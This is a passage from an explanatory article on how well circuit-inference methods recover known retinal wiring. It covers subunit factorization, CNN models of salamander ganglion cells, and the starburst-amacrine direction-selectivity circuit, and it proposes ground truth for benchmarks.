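| Kinger and colleagues | 0.581 | 0.637 |
| Correlation | 0.576 | 0.596 |
| Granger causality | 0.548 | 0.602 |

All three methods matched the signal map better than the wiring, but none matched either very closely. The new method scored 0.83 on a simulated network of 20 neurons, so the low scores may be partly due to the data. The recordings have only four snapshots per second, too few to show the order of faster events. Kinger and colleagues also consider both maps incomplete.

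A fair benchmark would count a pair as unconnected only if it passed Randi and colleagues' test for having no connection, and would leave out undecided pairs. It would also need a ceiling like the one Creamer and colleagues used. Researchers could set it by scoring a signal map built from half of the worms against a map built from the other half. If the first map scored 0.70, a tool that reached 0.637 would be doing well, but if it scored 0.95, the tool would be missing most of what it could detect from the recordings.

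## Finding a retinal neuron's inputs from its output

The crab and worm studies mostly tested whether a method could identify which neurons influence each other. In the retina, researchers have tested a feature-discovery method that breaks one neuron's response into candidate inputs, and checked the candidates by recording from the cells that supply those inputs.

### The layers of the retina

Photoreceptors at the back of the eye turn light into electrical signals and pass them to bipolar cells, which pass them to ganglion cells. The fibres of the ganglion cells form the optic nerve, which carries their spikes to the brain. Horizontal cells modify the signals where photoreceptors meet bipolar cells, and amacrine cells, most of them inhibitory, modify the signals by acting on bipolar and ganglion cells. Bipolar, horizontal and amacrine cells are all interneurons.

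A cell's receptive field is the part of the image where a change in light affects that cell. ON cells respond when this part gets brighter, and OFF cells respond when it gets darker. Many receptive fields also have a surround, an outer ring where light has the opposite effect.

A ganglion cell pools the signals of many bipolar cells, so its receptive field contains several smaller ones. A bipolar cell's synapse transmits increases in the cell's activity much better than decreases. So if an image excites one bipolar cell and suppresses its neighbour, the two effects don't cancel, and the ganglion cell can still respond. The ganglion cell's spikes therefore contain information about its separate inputs. Neuroscientists call each small filter inside the receptive field a subunit, and suspect that it corresponds to one bipolar cell.

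### Factorizing the images that precede spikes

Liu, Schreyer and colleagues (2017), in *Inference of neuronal functional circuitry with spike-triggered non-negative matrix factorization*, introduced a method that looks for subunits using only a ganglion cell's spikes and the images on the screen. It works as follows:

1. Show an isolated salamander retina a fine checkerboard in which every square turns black or white at random 30 times a second, and record the ganglion cells' spikes.
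2. For each spike, take the preceding 670 milliseconds of the stimulus. The average of these clips, called the spike-triggered average, is a standard estimate of the receptive field, but it merges all the subunits.
3. Reduce each clip to a single picture by averaging its frames, giving more weight to the delays at which light affects the cell most.
4. Put the pictures into a table $S$, with a row for each spike and a column for each pixel, and factorize it.
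5. Keep the resulting patterns that are compact or strongly affect the cell's firing, and discard the rest as noise.

The factorization in step 4 resembles the one that Jonas and Kording applied to the microprocessor:

$$\min_{W,\;M \ge 0}\; \lVert S - WM \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \sum_j \lVert M_j \rVert_1^2$$

Each row of $M$ is a module, a pattern of pixels, and $W$ contains the amount of each module in each picture. The modules have to be non-negative, but the pictures and the amounts can be negative because a square can be darker or brighter than average. The second term, in which $M_j$ is the column for pixel $j$, discourages solutions where a pixel belongs to several modules. Liu and colleagues set $\lambda$, the strength of this penalty, to 0.1. They always used 20 modules, more than the number of subunits they expected. In one common type of ganglion cell, about eight to ten of the modules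 were subunits.

An example with four pixels shows why this can work. Pixels $a$ and $b$ feed one subunit, pixels $c$ and $d$ feed another, and each pixel is randomly $+1$ or $-1$. Each subunit adds its two pixel values and outputs the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise. The ganglion cell fires in proportion to the sum of the two outputs.

The first subunit is active only when $a$ and $b$ are both $+1$, and it causes half of the spikes. Pixels $a$ and $b$ therefore match before all of those spikes and half of the others, or 75% in total, while $a$ and $c$ match before only 50%. The factorization uses such differences to group $a$ with $b$ and $c$ with $d$. If the subunits also transmitted negative totals, the cell would add up all four pixels, every pair would match equally often, and the factorization could not find the groups.

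Liu and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated ganglion cell with five overlapping subunits and recovered all five from 3,500 spikes. With added noise or fewer spikes, the method began to miss some subunits but still recovered others correctly. Jia, Xing and colleagues later used it to recover the inputs of simulated neurons in networks with several layers (*Dissecting cascade computational components in spiking neural networks*, 2021). But they set the number of modules to the true number of input cells, which an experimenter wouldn't know.

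### Why another method found waves

Liu and colleagues also analysed the same pictures with spike-triggered covariance, an older method. It measures how each pair of pixels varies together across the pictures, after subtracting the average picture, and then finds the patterns along which the pictures vary unusually much or little. In the four-pixel example, the table of covariances is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 & -0.25 & -0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 & -0.25 & -0.25 \\ -0.25 & -0.25 & 0.75 & 0.25 \\ -0.25 & -0.25 & 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

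The variance is greatest, at 1.5, along the pattern $(1, 1, -1, -1)$, which is the first subunit minus the second. It is 0.5 along every pattern perpendicular to that one. With many subunits side by side, the method produces patterns that alternate between positive and negative across the receptive field, like waves of different lengths. Liu and colleagues found such patterns in their data instead of compact subunits. There were also too many pixels for the method to separate the relevant patterns clearly from noise.

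The wave-like patterns are combinations of the subunits. Adding $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ to the average picture, which is proportional to $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, gives the first subunit, and subtracting it gives the second. The method can therefore identify the right set of combinations without identifying the parts. Requiring the modules to be non-negative rules out patterns that subtract one part from another. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* (Beyeler, Rounds and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the same difference with faces, which one can describe by adding and subtracting whole faces or by adding eyes, noses and mouths.

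Liu and colleagues credit the sign constraint for the compact subunits, but that constraint alone doesn't guarantee them in the four-pixel example. The modules $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ and $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ are non-negative and can rebuild the pictures just as well as the true subunits. The second term of the formula discourages this solution because $a$ and $b$ belong to both modules. The result therefore depends on $\lambda$ as well as on the data.

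### Comparing the subunits with bipolar cells

To test whether the subunits were real, Liu and colleagues pushed a fine electrode into a bipolar cell while recording the spikes of nearby ganglion cells. They mapped the bipolar cell's receptive field from its voltage and compared it with the subunits they inferred from the ganglion cells. The inference did not use the bipolar cell's signal, so this ground truth is independent of the method.

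They recorded 20 bipolar cells and excluded three whose receptive fields overlapped with those of two or fewer recorded ganglion cells. For the other 17, they drew an outline around each receptive field and each subunit and calculated

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{area inside both outlines}}{\text{area inside at least one outline}}$$

Nine of the 17 cells had an overlap above 0.5 with at least one subunit, and the best match reached 0.86. If the two areas are the same size, an overlap of 0.5 means they share two-thirds of their area, and 0.86 means they share 92%.

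Some subunits would overlap a bipolar cell by chance, since each cell had many subunits nearby. Liu and colleagues therefore rotated the ganglion cells' receptive fields at random and swapped their positions, 1,000 times for each bipolar cell, recording the largest overlap each time. Across all 17 cells, overlaps as large as the real ones would be unlikely to arise this way ($p = 0.0068$). This is good evidence that the method finds real inputs, although it doesn't show that each of the nine matches is correct.

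The other eight cells are harder to interpret. Some may have had no connection to the recorded ganglion cells, because bipolar and ganglion cells come in many types and a bipolar cell doesn't connect to every ganglion cell nearby. Others may have been inputs that the method missed. Even if all nine matches are correct, recall for these cells could be anywhere from 53% (9 of 17) to 100%. Precision is also unknown, because the researchers recorded one bipolar cell at a time and most subunits had no recorded bipolar cell to be compared with.

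Injecting current into each bipolar cell and seeing which ganglion cells respond would narrow the range, though signals can also travel through intermediate cells. Liu and colleagues injected current in some experiments, but they used the responses to confirm that they had found a bipolar cell, not to score the method.

They also compared subunits from different ganglion cells. Neighbouring ganglion cells can receive input from the same bipolar cell, so a correct method should sometimes find the same subunit twice, from separate sets of spikes. Among ganglion cells of one type, 69 pairs of subunits had an overlap above 0.5, compared with about 25 when the researchers shuffled the cells' positions. Another 49 pairs between these cells and direction-selective ones overlapped this much, compared with about 11 after shuffling.

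For 46 ganglion cells, a model with subunits was also better than one with a single filter at ranking 300 photographs by the number of spikes they triggered. Scrambling the pixels between subunits made the predictions worse, so the improvement depended on the subunits' layout and not just on having several filters.

The method has limitations that more data would not remove. It can't find a bipolar cell's surround, because the surround has the opposite sign from the centre and the modules can't contain negative values. It also can't separate inputs that the ganglion cell simply adds up. Liu and colleagues restrict it to random checkerboards, because neighbouring pixels in natural images are correlated and the factorization would pick up those correlations. Jia and colleagues report that it also worked with natural images, but only in simulations.

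A public data set, *Liu etal 2017 RGC spiketrains for STNMF*, contains five of the ganglion-cell recordings, so other researchers can run new methods on the same cells. Scoring those methods in the same way would also require the bipolar-cell recordings.

### Larger subunits in the primate retina

Shah, Brackbill and colleagues (2020), in *Inference of nonlinear receptive field subunits with spike-triggered clustering*, approached the same problem by fitting an explicit model to ganglion cells from macaque monkeys:

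$$\text{firing rate} = g\Big(\sum_n w_n\, e^{K_n \cdot X}\Big)$$

Here $X$ is the picture, $K_n$ is the filter of subunit $n$, and $w_n \ge 0$ is its weight. The function $g$ levels off at high values. The method divides the credit for each spike among the subunits, recalculates each filter as a weighted average of the pictures that preceded spikes, and repeats both steps. Filters can contain negative values, so the method doesn't rule out surrounds in advance.

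Shah and colleagues chose the number of subunits that best predicted data they had not used for fitting. In 91 OFF parasol cells, a common type of primate ganglion cell, the best number was typically four to six. The subunits were compact and covered the receptive field with little overlap, but they were larger and fewer than the bipolar cells known to supply such ganglion cells. Each subunit probably represents several neighbouring bipolar cells. A simulation supports this explanation. When the researchers simulated a ganglion cell with a realistic number of bipolar cells and used equally coarse checkerboards, the method also merged inputs.

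The number of subunits that gave the best predictions was therefore not the number of real inputs, and it also depended on the size of the squares and the length of the recording. When the researchers allowed more subunits, an existing one usually split in two while the others changed little. With finer squares, even 97 minutes of data produced one filter that resembled the whole receptive field and four that were mostly noise. Adding a penalty for isolated pixels produced compact subunits again, but compactness is weaker evidence of a real input when the method rewards it.

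Shah and colleagues had no recordings from bipolar cells, so they tested the model with a new stimulus. From each frame of a random checkerboard, they subtracted the part that a cell with a single linear filter would respond to. In the four-pixel example, $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ is such a stimulus because its pixels sum to zero, yet it activates the first subunit. The real ganglion cells responded reliably, but a model with one subunit predicted almost none of this activity, with average correlations of 0.02, 0.12 and 0.03 in three retinas. Adding subunits improved the predictions until the model had about four to six. The experiment confirms that the cells combine their inputs nonlinearly, but it can't show whether a subunit is one bipolar cell or several.

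Shah and colleagues also compared their clustering method with the factorization on a simulated cell with five subunits. The factorization often mixed subunits together and gave different results from different starting points, while the clustering method separated them consistently. The setup favoured the clustering method, because the simulated cell followed the equation that this method assumes. The researchers also ran the factorization without its sparsity term and without the repeated random changes that Liu and colleagues consider crucial for avoiding poor solutions.

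Their criticism of $\lambda$ is more convincing, because its value can affect the size of the subunits and therefore how well they match bipolar cells. A fair test would fix $\lambda$ in advance.

### Hidden units that resemble interneurons

Both methods are used to find one layer of inputs. In *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023) tried to recover several stages of the retina at once. They trained a three-layer convolutional network to predict the firing of salamander ganglion cells. The first two layers each had eight types of unit, repeated across the image, and the third had one output for each ganglion cell. They trained separate networks on three retinas, with 26 ganglion cells in total, using either random checkerboards or photographs that jittered to imitate eye movements. The networks predicted responses to new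 photographs almost as accurately as the variability of the recordings allowed.

The researchers then tested whether the hidden units resembled real interneurons, although they had used only ganglion cells in training. They had recordings of 43 interneurons from other retinas: 7 bipolar cells, 26 amacrine cells and 10 cells that could have been either. For each interneuron, they showed a network the checkerboards used in the recording and searched all 16 types of hidden unit, at every position, for the unit whose activity correlated most strongly with the recording.

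Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the correlations with a ceiling, which they set by finding the best match to each interneuron among the other recorded interneurons. Because the cells had been in different places, they fitted a model to each one and used the models to simulate how both cells would respond to the stimulus at the same location. The best match in the network had about the same correlation as the best match among real cells.

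The comparison is demanding in one respect because the network had never received data from the interneurons or from the retinas that contained them. However, the ceiling may be too low because most of the recorded interneurons were OFF cells, so a cell of a rarer type may have had no real counterpart in the sample. Errors in the fitted models would also reduce the correlations between real cells.

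The search raises the network's score because it picks the best of 16 types at the best position. The researchers showed that networks with different random starting weights developed similar units, and that the units most like interneurons also tended to reappear in networks trained on other retinas. Searching an untrained network in the same way would show how much of the correlation comes from selection.

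Even a perfect correlation would not show that the network is wired like the retina. In the network, all signals pass through the second layer, whereas real bipolar cells also connect directly to ganglion cells. A hidden unit can excite some targets and inhibit others, which most retinal cells can't do. Maheswaranathan and colleagues accept that a layer need not correspond to a particular class of cell.

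The training images also limited which computations the networks learned. Networks trained on photographs reproduced several effects that biologists had discovered with flashes and moving bars, but they did not respond selectively to an object moving against its background. They did so only after the researchers trained them on films of swimming fish, which contain that kind of motion.

### Small circuits for known effects

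Predicting an effect doesn't explain it. In an earlier paper, Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019), in *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, used integrated gradients to find out which hidden units in such a network produce four known effects. They divided the output among the first-layer units instead of among the pixels:

$$r(t) = \sum_{c,x,y} \left[\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_{cxy}}\bigg|_{\alpha s(t)} d\alpha\right] (W_{cxy} * s)(t)$$

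Here $r$ is the predicted firing rate, $F$ is the network's output, $s$ is the recent stimulus, and $z_{cxy}$ is the activity of the unit of type $c$ at position $(x, y)$. The bracketed term is the unit's average influence on the output as the stimulus goes from blank to full strength. The last factor is the unit's filtered response to the stimulus.

There are 10,368 of these units, but a flash that covers the whole screen affects all units of one type equally. Tanaka and colleagues could therefore add up the contributions by type, leaving eight numbers for flashes and 288 for moving bars. They kept the units with large contributions and built a smaller circuit from them:

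| Effect in ganglion cells | Circuit from the network | Earlier explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A larger change in contrast causes earlier spikes | Fast OFF excitation, cut short by slow ON inhibition | The same two pathways |
| A moving bar that turns back causes a burst after a fixed delay | One type of unit causes the burst and another cuts it short | Broadly similar |
| Activity shifts towards the front of a moving bar | One type excites and another inhibits behind the bar | Broadly similar |
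| A burst follows when a regular series of flashes stops | One OFF and two ON pathways | Two models, neither adequate |

The first three circuits agree with explanations that biologists had already developed, partly from experiments with drugs. The agreement is encouraging, but the researchers knew those explanations in advance, and neither this study nor the later one tested its circuits with new experiments in tissue.

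The later study, by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, used the same attribution method but arrived at different circuits. It found that timing differences between excitation and inhibition within both the ON and OFF pathways contribute to the first effect. For the burst after the flashes stop, it reported two OFF types and one ON type, whereas Tanaka and colleagues had reported one OFF and two ON. Some of this disagreement may come from labeling, because Tanaka and colleagues classified these units by their net effect on the ganglion cell, not just by their own filters.

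That burst, called the omitted stimulus response, is the best test of the approach because the network produced a new hypothesis. It comes at a fixed delay after the missing flash was due, so if the interval between flashes is 10 milliseconds longer, the burst comes about 10 milliseconds later after the last flash. Tanaka and colleagues attribute this to two ON pathways with different timing. One responds mainly to the last flash, while the other also adds up earlier flashes, so it contributes more when the flashes are close together.

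Ebert, Buffet and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal pattern recognition in retinal ganglion cells is mediated by dynamical inhibitory synapses*, investigated the burst's timing in mouse retinas by using strychnine to block the amacrine cells that signal with glycine. In 12 ganglion cells, the burst remained, but its timing hardly depended on the interval between flashes. Each extra millisecond between flashes delayed the burst by an average of 1.13 milliseconds without the drug and 0.07 milliseconds with it. They explain the normal dependence on the interval with an inhibitory synapse that weakens with repeated use. Rapid flashes weaken it more, so it delays the burst less. Their model also predicted that the timing would be accurate only after enough flashes, and they confirmed this in further experiments.

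These results are evidence against an explanation that relies only on two ON pathways with different timing, but they don't refute it for the salamander. Ebert and colleagues studied ON ganglion cells in a different species, whereas 25 of the 26 cells behind the 2023 networks were OFF types. The drug experiment would be difficult to repeat in the network because its hidden units can both excite and inhibit, so no group of units corresponds to the blocked amacrine cells. In the retina itself, nobody has yet identified the cells responsible, according to *The mysterious middlemen making your vision pop*, a review of amacrine cells.

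## How the retina detects the direction of motion

Some ganglion cells are direction selective, meaning they fire strongly when an object crosses their receptive field in one direction (the preferred direction) and hardly at all when it moves the opposite way (the null direction). Photoreceptors don't have this property, so the retina must compute it. As a test case, this circuit goes a step beyond subunits because biologists know a good deal about how its inputs combine as well as what they are.

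The usual measure is the direction selectivity index:

$$\mathrm{DSI} = \frac{P - N}{P + N}$$

Here $P$ and $N$ are the numbers of spikes for motion in the preferred and null directions. A cell that fires 18 spikes one way and 2 the other has an index of 16/20, or 0.8. The index is 0 if the responses are equal and 1 if the cell is silent for null motion. Noisy responses can bias the index upward. If an untuned cell happens to fire 6 spikes one way and 4 the other, and the experimenter calls the first direction preferred, the index is 0.2. The index describes only the output, so it can't show whether the circuit boosts the response to preferred motion or suppresses the response to null motion.

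### Inhibition from the null side

To decide between those two possibilities, Barlow and Levick (1965), in *The Mechanism of Directionally Selective Units in Rabbit's Retina*, recorded from ganglion cells that respond both when a spot of light appears and when it disappears. A map of a cell's responses to stationary spots didn't predict its preferred direction, which stayed the same whether the object was black or white.

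They first tried to find the mechanism by flashing two spots in one order and then the other, but the results were too variable to interpret because they didn't know how far apart to put the spots. So they moved an edge behind a slit and narrowed the slit until the two directions gave the same response. In ten cells, the narrowest slit that still revealed a difference was between 6 and 24 arcminutes wide (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree), while a whole receptive field was 3 degrees or more across. The receptive field therefore had to contain many copies of the mechanism, perhaps a dozen or more. The spots in the first experiment had always been at least about a degree apart, which is more than the width of any of these slits.

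With two narrow slits close together, the order mattered. The table gives the average number of spikes from one cell when the lights behind the slits went off:

| Distance between slits (arcminutes) | Sum of responses to each slit alone | Null order | Preferred order | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 14.0 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 0.15 |
| 34 | 16.4 | 4.6 | 14.9 | 0.53 |
| 17 | 13.2 | 3.2 | 19.8 | 0.72 |
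| 8 | 14.0 | 1.8 | 17.7 | 0.82 |

The second column lets us separate suppression from boosting. At 8 arcminutes, the null order produced 12.2 fewer spikes than the two slits did separately, and the preferred order produced 3.7 more. The index would have been 0.77 with suppression alone and 0.12 with the boost alone. Barlow and Levick concluded that inhibition was the main cause, but noted that individual responses varied a lot and that the experiment needed to be repeated more systematically.

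In the Barlow-Levick model, each small region of the receptive field can block the response from its neighbour on one side. If A and B are neighbouring regions and the preferred direction runs from A to B, light on B excites the ganglion cell and also inhibits A's pathway. The inhibition arrives later or lasts longer than the excitation. When an object moves from A to B, A's signal passes before the inhibition arrives. When it moves from B to A, the inhibition is already active and blocks A's signal.

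This explains three odd observations. A spot moving steadily in the null direction produced no spikes, but one that paused inside the receptive field produced a burst when it moved again, because the inhibition had faded. Null motion had no effect at about 5 degrees per second but raised the firing rate at about 0.7 degrees per second, because the inhibition had time to decay before the slower spot reached the next region. Small movements in either direction made the cell fire at the edge that preferred motion crosses first, because a spot that stays there never enters the neighbouring region that would inhibit the response.

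Barlow and Levick also inferred that the inhibitory pathway must branch off before the point where the veto acts, because halfway through a null sweep, a region whose own signal has been blocked still blocks the next one. Their experiments identified much of the computation but not the parts that perform it. They guessed provisionally that horizontal cells carry the inhibition from photoreceptors to bipolar cells, which was wrong about both the cell and the layer. They also mentioned, but did not adopt, an alternative closer to what biologists later found, in which inhibition blocks one branch of the ganglion cell's dendrites (its input fibres).

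### Starburst cells and their wiring

The inhibition comes from starburst amacrine cells, whose dendrites radiate from the cell body. These cells have no axon, and their output synapses are on the outer parts of the dendrites. They release two chemical signals: GABA, which inhibits ganglion cells, and acetylcholine, which excites them.

In 2002, Thomas Euler, Peter Detwiler and Winfried Denk filled starburst cells in rabbit retinas with a dye that reveals calcium, then watched the dendrites under a microscope while showing the retina moving patterns. Calcium rose more in a dendrite when the pattern moved outwards, from the cell body to the tip, than when it moved inwards. Each dendrite therefore responds best to motion in the direction it points, such as westward motion for a dendrite that points west, and the cell as a whole has no preferred direction.

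This suggests that a ganglion cell that prefers eastward motion should receive inhibition from branches that point west, since these are most active when the cell should be silent. Recordings from pairs of cells had already shown that starburst cells inhibit a ganglion cell more strongly if they lie on its null side, the side from which motion opposite to its preferred direction approaches. But the recordings couldn't show whether these starburst cells made more synapses or stronger ones, or whether the position of the cell body mattered more than the direction of the branch.

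Briggman, Helmstaedter and Denk (2011), in *Wiring specificity in the direction-selectivity circuit of the retina*, measured function and wiring in the same piece of mouse retina. They recorded calcium signals from 634 cells while bars moved across the retina in eight directions. They found 25 direction-selective ganglion cells of the type that responds to both light and dark, which fell into four groups with preferred directions 90 degrees apart. Then they fixed the tissue and imaged a block of 350 by 300 by 60 micrometres with an electron microscope, removing slices 23 nanometres thick. They used blood vessels as landmarks to find the recorded cells again.

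They traced six of the ganglion cells and 24 starburst cells, and found 831 places where a swelling on a starburst dendrite wrapped around a ganglion cell's dendrite. The stain did not show the inside of the cells, so they checked 43 contacts of this shape in a second retina with a conventional stain. All 43 had the internal structure of a synapse.

The starburst branches mostly pointed opposite to the ganglion cell's preferred direction, at an average angle of 165 degrees to it. Starburst cells within 45 degrees of the null side made 524 of the synapses, compared with 41 from cells within 45 degrees of the preferred side. The asymmetry between the two sides is therefore at least partly due to the number of synapses.

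Briggman and colleagues separated the effect of the cell body's position from that of the branch's direction by looking at starburst cells that lay to one side, between 45 and 135 degrees from the null direction. They found that 75% of the synapses were on branches that pointed closer to the null direction than the line between the two cell bodies did. If only position mattered, a cell's branches should have connected equally often whether they bent towards the null direction or away from it. Places where the cells merely touched showed no bias, so the bias in synapses doesn't come from which branches happened to be nearby.

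This is unusually good ground truth for wiring, because the researchers determined each ganglion cell's preferred direction before they traced its connections, and neither step involved a lesion. The images don't show whether a synapse excites or inhibits, so Briggman and colleagues relied on the paired recordings and on experiments in which drugs that block GABA also blocked direction selectivity.

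### Two lesion studies that disagreed

Before this wiring map existed, biologists removed starburst cells to test whether they were necessary. In 1997, Shigang He and Richard Masland used a laser to kill starburst cells near a ganglion cell they were recording from in the rabbit retina. The ganglion cell remained direction-selective, which suggested that the computation didn't depend on starburst cells. In 2001, Yoshida and colleagues genetically modified mice so that a toxin would destroy their starburst cells. The ganglion cells lost their direction selectivity, and the mice lost the reflex that makes the eyes follow a moving scene.

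The difference in species between the two studies doesn't explain the conflict. After Amthor (2002) destroyed starburst cells with a different toxin, the direction selectivity of the ganglion cells fell. *Two mechanisms for direction selectivity in a model of the primate starburst* cites both toxin studies and states in its introduction that the loss occurs in rabbits as well as mice.

A more likely explanation is that the laser left too many starburst cells alive. Their dendrites overlap heavily. Briggman and colleagues estimate that a mouse retina has about 2,000 starburst cells per square millimetre, in two layers. If each layer has half of them and the dendrites reach 0.1 millimetres from the cell body, about 30 cells in each layer cover any given point. Killing several of them would leave many others to supply the inhibition. The toxins acted on the whole population, including cells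 the laser would have missed. An experimenter with only the laser result would have excluded the most important cell type from the circuit, by assuming that killing some of its cells was enough to test the whole type.

Toxins might also damage other cells or cause the retina to rewire. Amthor found no change in the shape of the ganglion cells' dendrites and no obvious change in the responses of a small sample of other ganglion cells. Slow rewiring can't fully explain the loss of direction selectivity, because switching starburst cells off reversibly also reduces it, as *Analogous Convergence of Sustained and Transient Inputs in Parallel On and Off* notes.

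Amthor injected dye and identified the ganglion cells by their shape. After the toxin, a ganglion cell that has lost its selectivity no longer looks direction-selective in a recording, so choosing cells by their responses would have kept only those that were still selective. In the cells identified by shape, responses to preferred motion had fallen and responses to null motion had risen, as one would expect after losing a cell that supplies both excitation and inhibition.

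### Necessary cells with an unnecessary preference

Ganglion cells can be direction-selective even when starburst dendrites are not. *Retinal direction selectivity in the absence of asymmetric starburst amacrine cell responses* (Hanson, Sethuramanujam and colleagues, 2019) showed this in mice by combining the deletion of a GABA receptor with stimulation by light-sensitive proteins. This left the starburst cells in place but made their dendrites respond equally to motion in both directions. The ganglion cells remained almost as direction-selective as before.

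Hanson and colleagues attribute this to timing. Starburst cells connect to ganglion cells in different patterns through their acetylcholine and GABA synapses, so the delay between excitation and inhibition depends on the direction of motion. This is close to the original Barlow-Levick model, in which the inhibition only has to come from the correct side and the inhibitory cell doesn't have to be direction-selective.

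Removing the starburst cells stops the ganglion cells from computing direction, but removing only the starburst cells' directional preference does not, because the ganglion cells have a second way of computing it. A tool that removed only the preference would therefore miss its contribution, just as patching can miss a component that has a backup. Hanson and colleagues found that the two mechanisms normally work together as an object crosses the receptive field.

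### How a starburst branch gets its preference

The largest remaining dispute is about the branches themselves. *Analogous Convergence of Sustained and Transient Inputs in Parallel On and Off* sorts the proposals by whether they rely on excitation or inhibition, and by whether they place the asymmetry in the wiring or in the dendrite's electrical properties.

Kim, Greene and colleagues (2014) proposed in *Space-time wiring specificity supports direction selectivity in the retina* that direction selectivity comes from excitatory wiring. Suppose slow bipolar cells connect to the part of a branch near the cell body, faster ones connect further out, and the slow ones lag by 100 milliseconds. An object moving outwards takes another 100 milliseconds to get from the first group to the second, so both signals arrive together. If it moves inwards, the fast signal arrives first and the slow one follows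 200 milliseconds later. The total input is the same either way, but outward motion produces a peak twice as high. A threshold can turn the higher peak into a stronger output.

To look for this arrangement, the researchers used electron microscope images collected by Briggman and colleagues. They reconstructed 195 bipolar cells and 79 starburst cells, all from the Off pathway, with help from volunteers playing the online game EyeWire. Type 2 bipolar cells mostly touched starburst dendrites near the cell body, and type 3a cells mostly touched them further out. Earlier recordings had shown that type 2 cells respond 50 to 100 milliseconds later than type 3a cells, which is consistent with a preference for outward motion.

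Their model of a branch's output $O$ at time $t$ is

$$O(t) = \left[\int\!\!\int W(x,\,t-t')\,I(x,t')\,dx\,dt'\right]_+, \qquad W(x,t) = U_s(x)\,v_s(t) + U_t(x)\,v_t(t)$$

Here $I$ is the brightness at position $x$ and time $t'$, and $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. $U_s$ and $U_t$, estimated from the contact areas, describe where the type 2 and type 3a cells connect, and $v_s$ and $v_t$ describe how these cells respond over time. Type 2 cells give a sustained response, while type 3a cells give a brief one followed by a dip below the resting level, which cancels some of the type 2 signal during inward motion. The model therefore boosts the response to preferred motion, as the correlation detector proposed for insects does, and suppresses the response to null motion, as the Barlow-Levick model does.

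The evidence for this proposal is indirect, because the stain didn't show which contacts were synapses. Later images confirmed the general arrangement but showed that one of the cell types was different. According to *New insights into retinal circuits through EM connectomics*, the inputs near the cell body in the Off pathway come from type 1 and those further out from type 3a, and the On pathway has a similar arrangement of types 7 and 5.

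*Classical center-surround receptive fields facilitate novel object detection in retinal bipolar cells* reports that attempts to check the timing have also produced conflicting results, and that all of the earlier work measured bipolar cells with stationary stimuli. How quickly a bipolar cell's response rises and falls for a stationary object is only weakly correlated with the response's timing for a moving one, so the earlier measurements may not show what the starburst cell receives during motion. Two more recent studies support the explanation based on bipolar inputs. Srivastava, de Rosenroll and colleagues (2022), in *Spatiotemporal properties of glutamate input support direction selectivity in the dendrites*, credit the timing and position of the signals, while Gaynes, Budoff and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous presynaptic receptive fields contribute to directional tuning in starburst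 amacrine cells*, credit differences between the bipolar cells' receptive fields.

A rival explanation places the delay inside the dendrite, since a signal that enters near the cell body takes longer to reach the tip. Kim and colleagues object that if this were the only delay, a recording from the cell body would show a preference for inward motion, and it doesn't. They accept that the dendrite's active electrical properties could make the explanation work. Hausselt, Euler and colleagues had argued for a mechanism within the dendrite in *A Dendrite-Autonomous Mechanism for Direction Selectivity in Retinal Starburst Amacrine Cells* (2007), after recording the cells' responses to expanding and contracting rings.

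The third candidate is inhibition between starburst cells, which could let a branch that responds to westward motion silence one that points east. This can't be the only cause, because starburst branches keep their preference when drugs block inhibition, but it may matter in some conditions. In *Stimulus-dependent recruitment of lateral inhibition underlies retinal direction selectivity*, Chen, Pei and colleagues (2016) used genetic methods either to block GABA release from starburst cells or to remove their GABA receptors. The Off pathway needed inhibition from other amacrine cells to work at its best, while the On pathway needed inhibition only when the background was noisy.

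The wiring also differs between species. *Species-specific wiring for direction selectivity in the mammalian retina* (Ding, Smith and colleagues, 2016) found that starburst cells connect to each other differently in mice and rabbits. The paper's model links this difference to eye size. An object that crosses 10 degrees of the visual field moves a shorter distance across a smaller retina, so mouse cells must respond to slower motion on the retina to detect the same motion in the world. Calcium recordings from mouse starburst dendrites agreed with the model. Researchers have since identified starburst cells in macaques and tested them for direction selectivity (*Origins of direction selectivity in the primate retina*). Because the wiring varies, a benchmark has to specify which species' wiring counts as correct.

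The excitatory inputs to ganglion cells may also depend on direction. *Spatiotemporally Asymmetric Excitation Supports Mammalian Retinal Motion Sensitivity* (Matsumoto, Briggman and Yonehara, 2019) reports that a different class of ganglion cells, which respond only to increases in light, receive excitation with different timing at different positions along their preferred axis. A talk abstract on the website World Wide describes direction selectivity in the output of bipolar cells, which depends on signals from starburst cells. If so, the circuit contains a loop, and it is too simple to say that direction selectivity first appears in starburst cells and then passes to ganglion cells.

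### Guessing the wiring from position

The wiring map can also be used to test methods that infer connections from the positions of cells. Briggman and colleagues inspected 9,260 places where a starburst dendrite came within 1.5 micrometres of a ganglion cell's dendrite. Only 831 were synapses, so a method that counted every close approach as a connection would have a precision of 9%. Counting only the 3,481 places where the cells touched would raise the precision to 24%. Neither method would reveal that synapses favour branches pointing in the null direction, because the touches as a whole don't show this bias. This may be why earlier light-microscope studies, which could count only close approaches, disagreed about whether the wiring was asymmetric.

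Kim and colleagues tested a subtler shortcut, which predicts how much two cell types touch from how much they overlap in depth. Bipolar types 3a, 3b and 4 lie at the same depth, so the method predicts similar contact with starburst cells, but type 3a made far more contact than the other two. Type 4 responds later than type 2, so if it connected to the outer dendrites as strongly as predicted, it would favour inward motion. A tool could therefore infer the opposite direction preference even if it got most of the anatomy roughly right.

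### The answer a tool should return

The settled entries below can serve as ground truth. A fair test would leave the provisional ones out of the score, or accept any explanation the evidence still allows. It would also include only questions that can be answered from the data the tool is given. A tool that has only a ganglion cell's spikes might recover the delayed veto, as Barlow and Levick did, but it couldn't be expected to identify the starburst cell.

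| Level | Correct answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cell types | Direction-selective ganglion cells that respond to both light and dark form four groups with different preferred directions | Settled |
| Cell types | Starburst cells are necessary for normal direction selectivity | Settled in mice and rabbits |
| Connections | Starburst branches that point in a ganglion cell's null direction make most of the starburst synapses onto it | Settled in mice |
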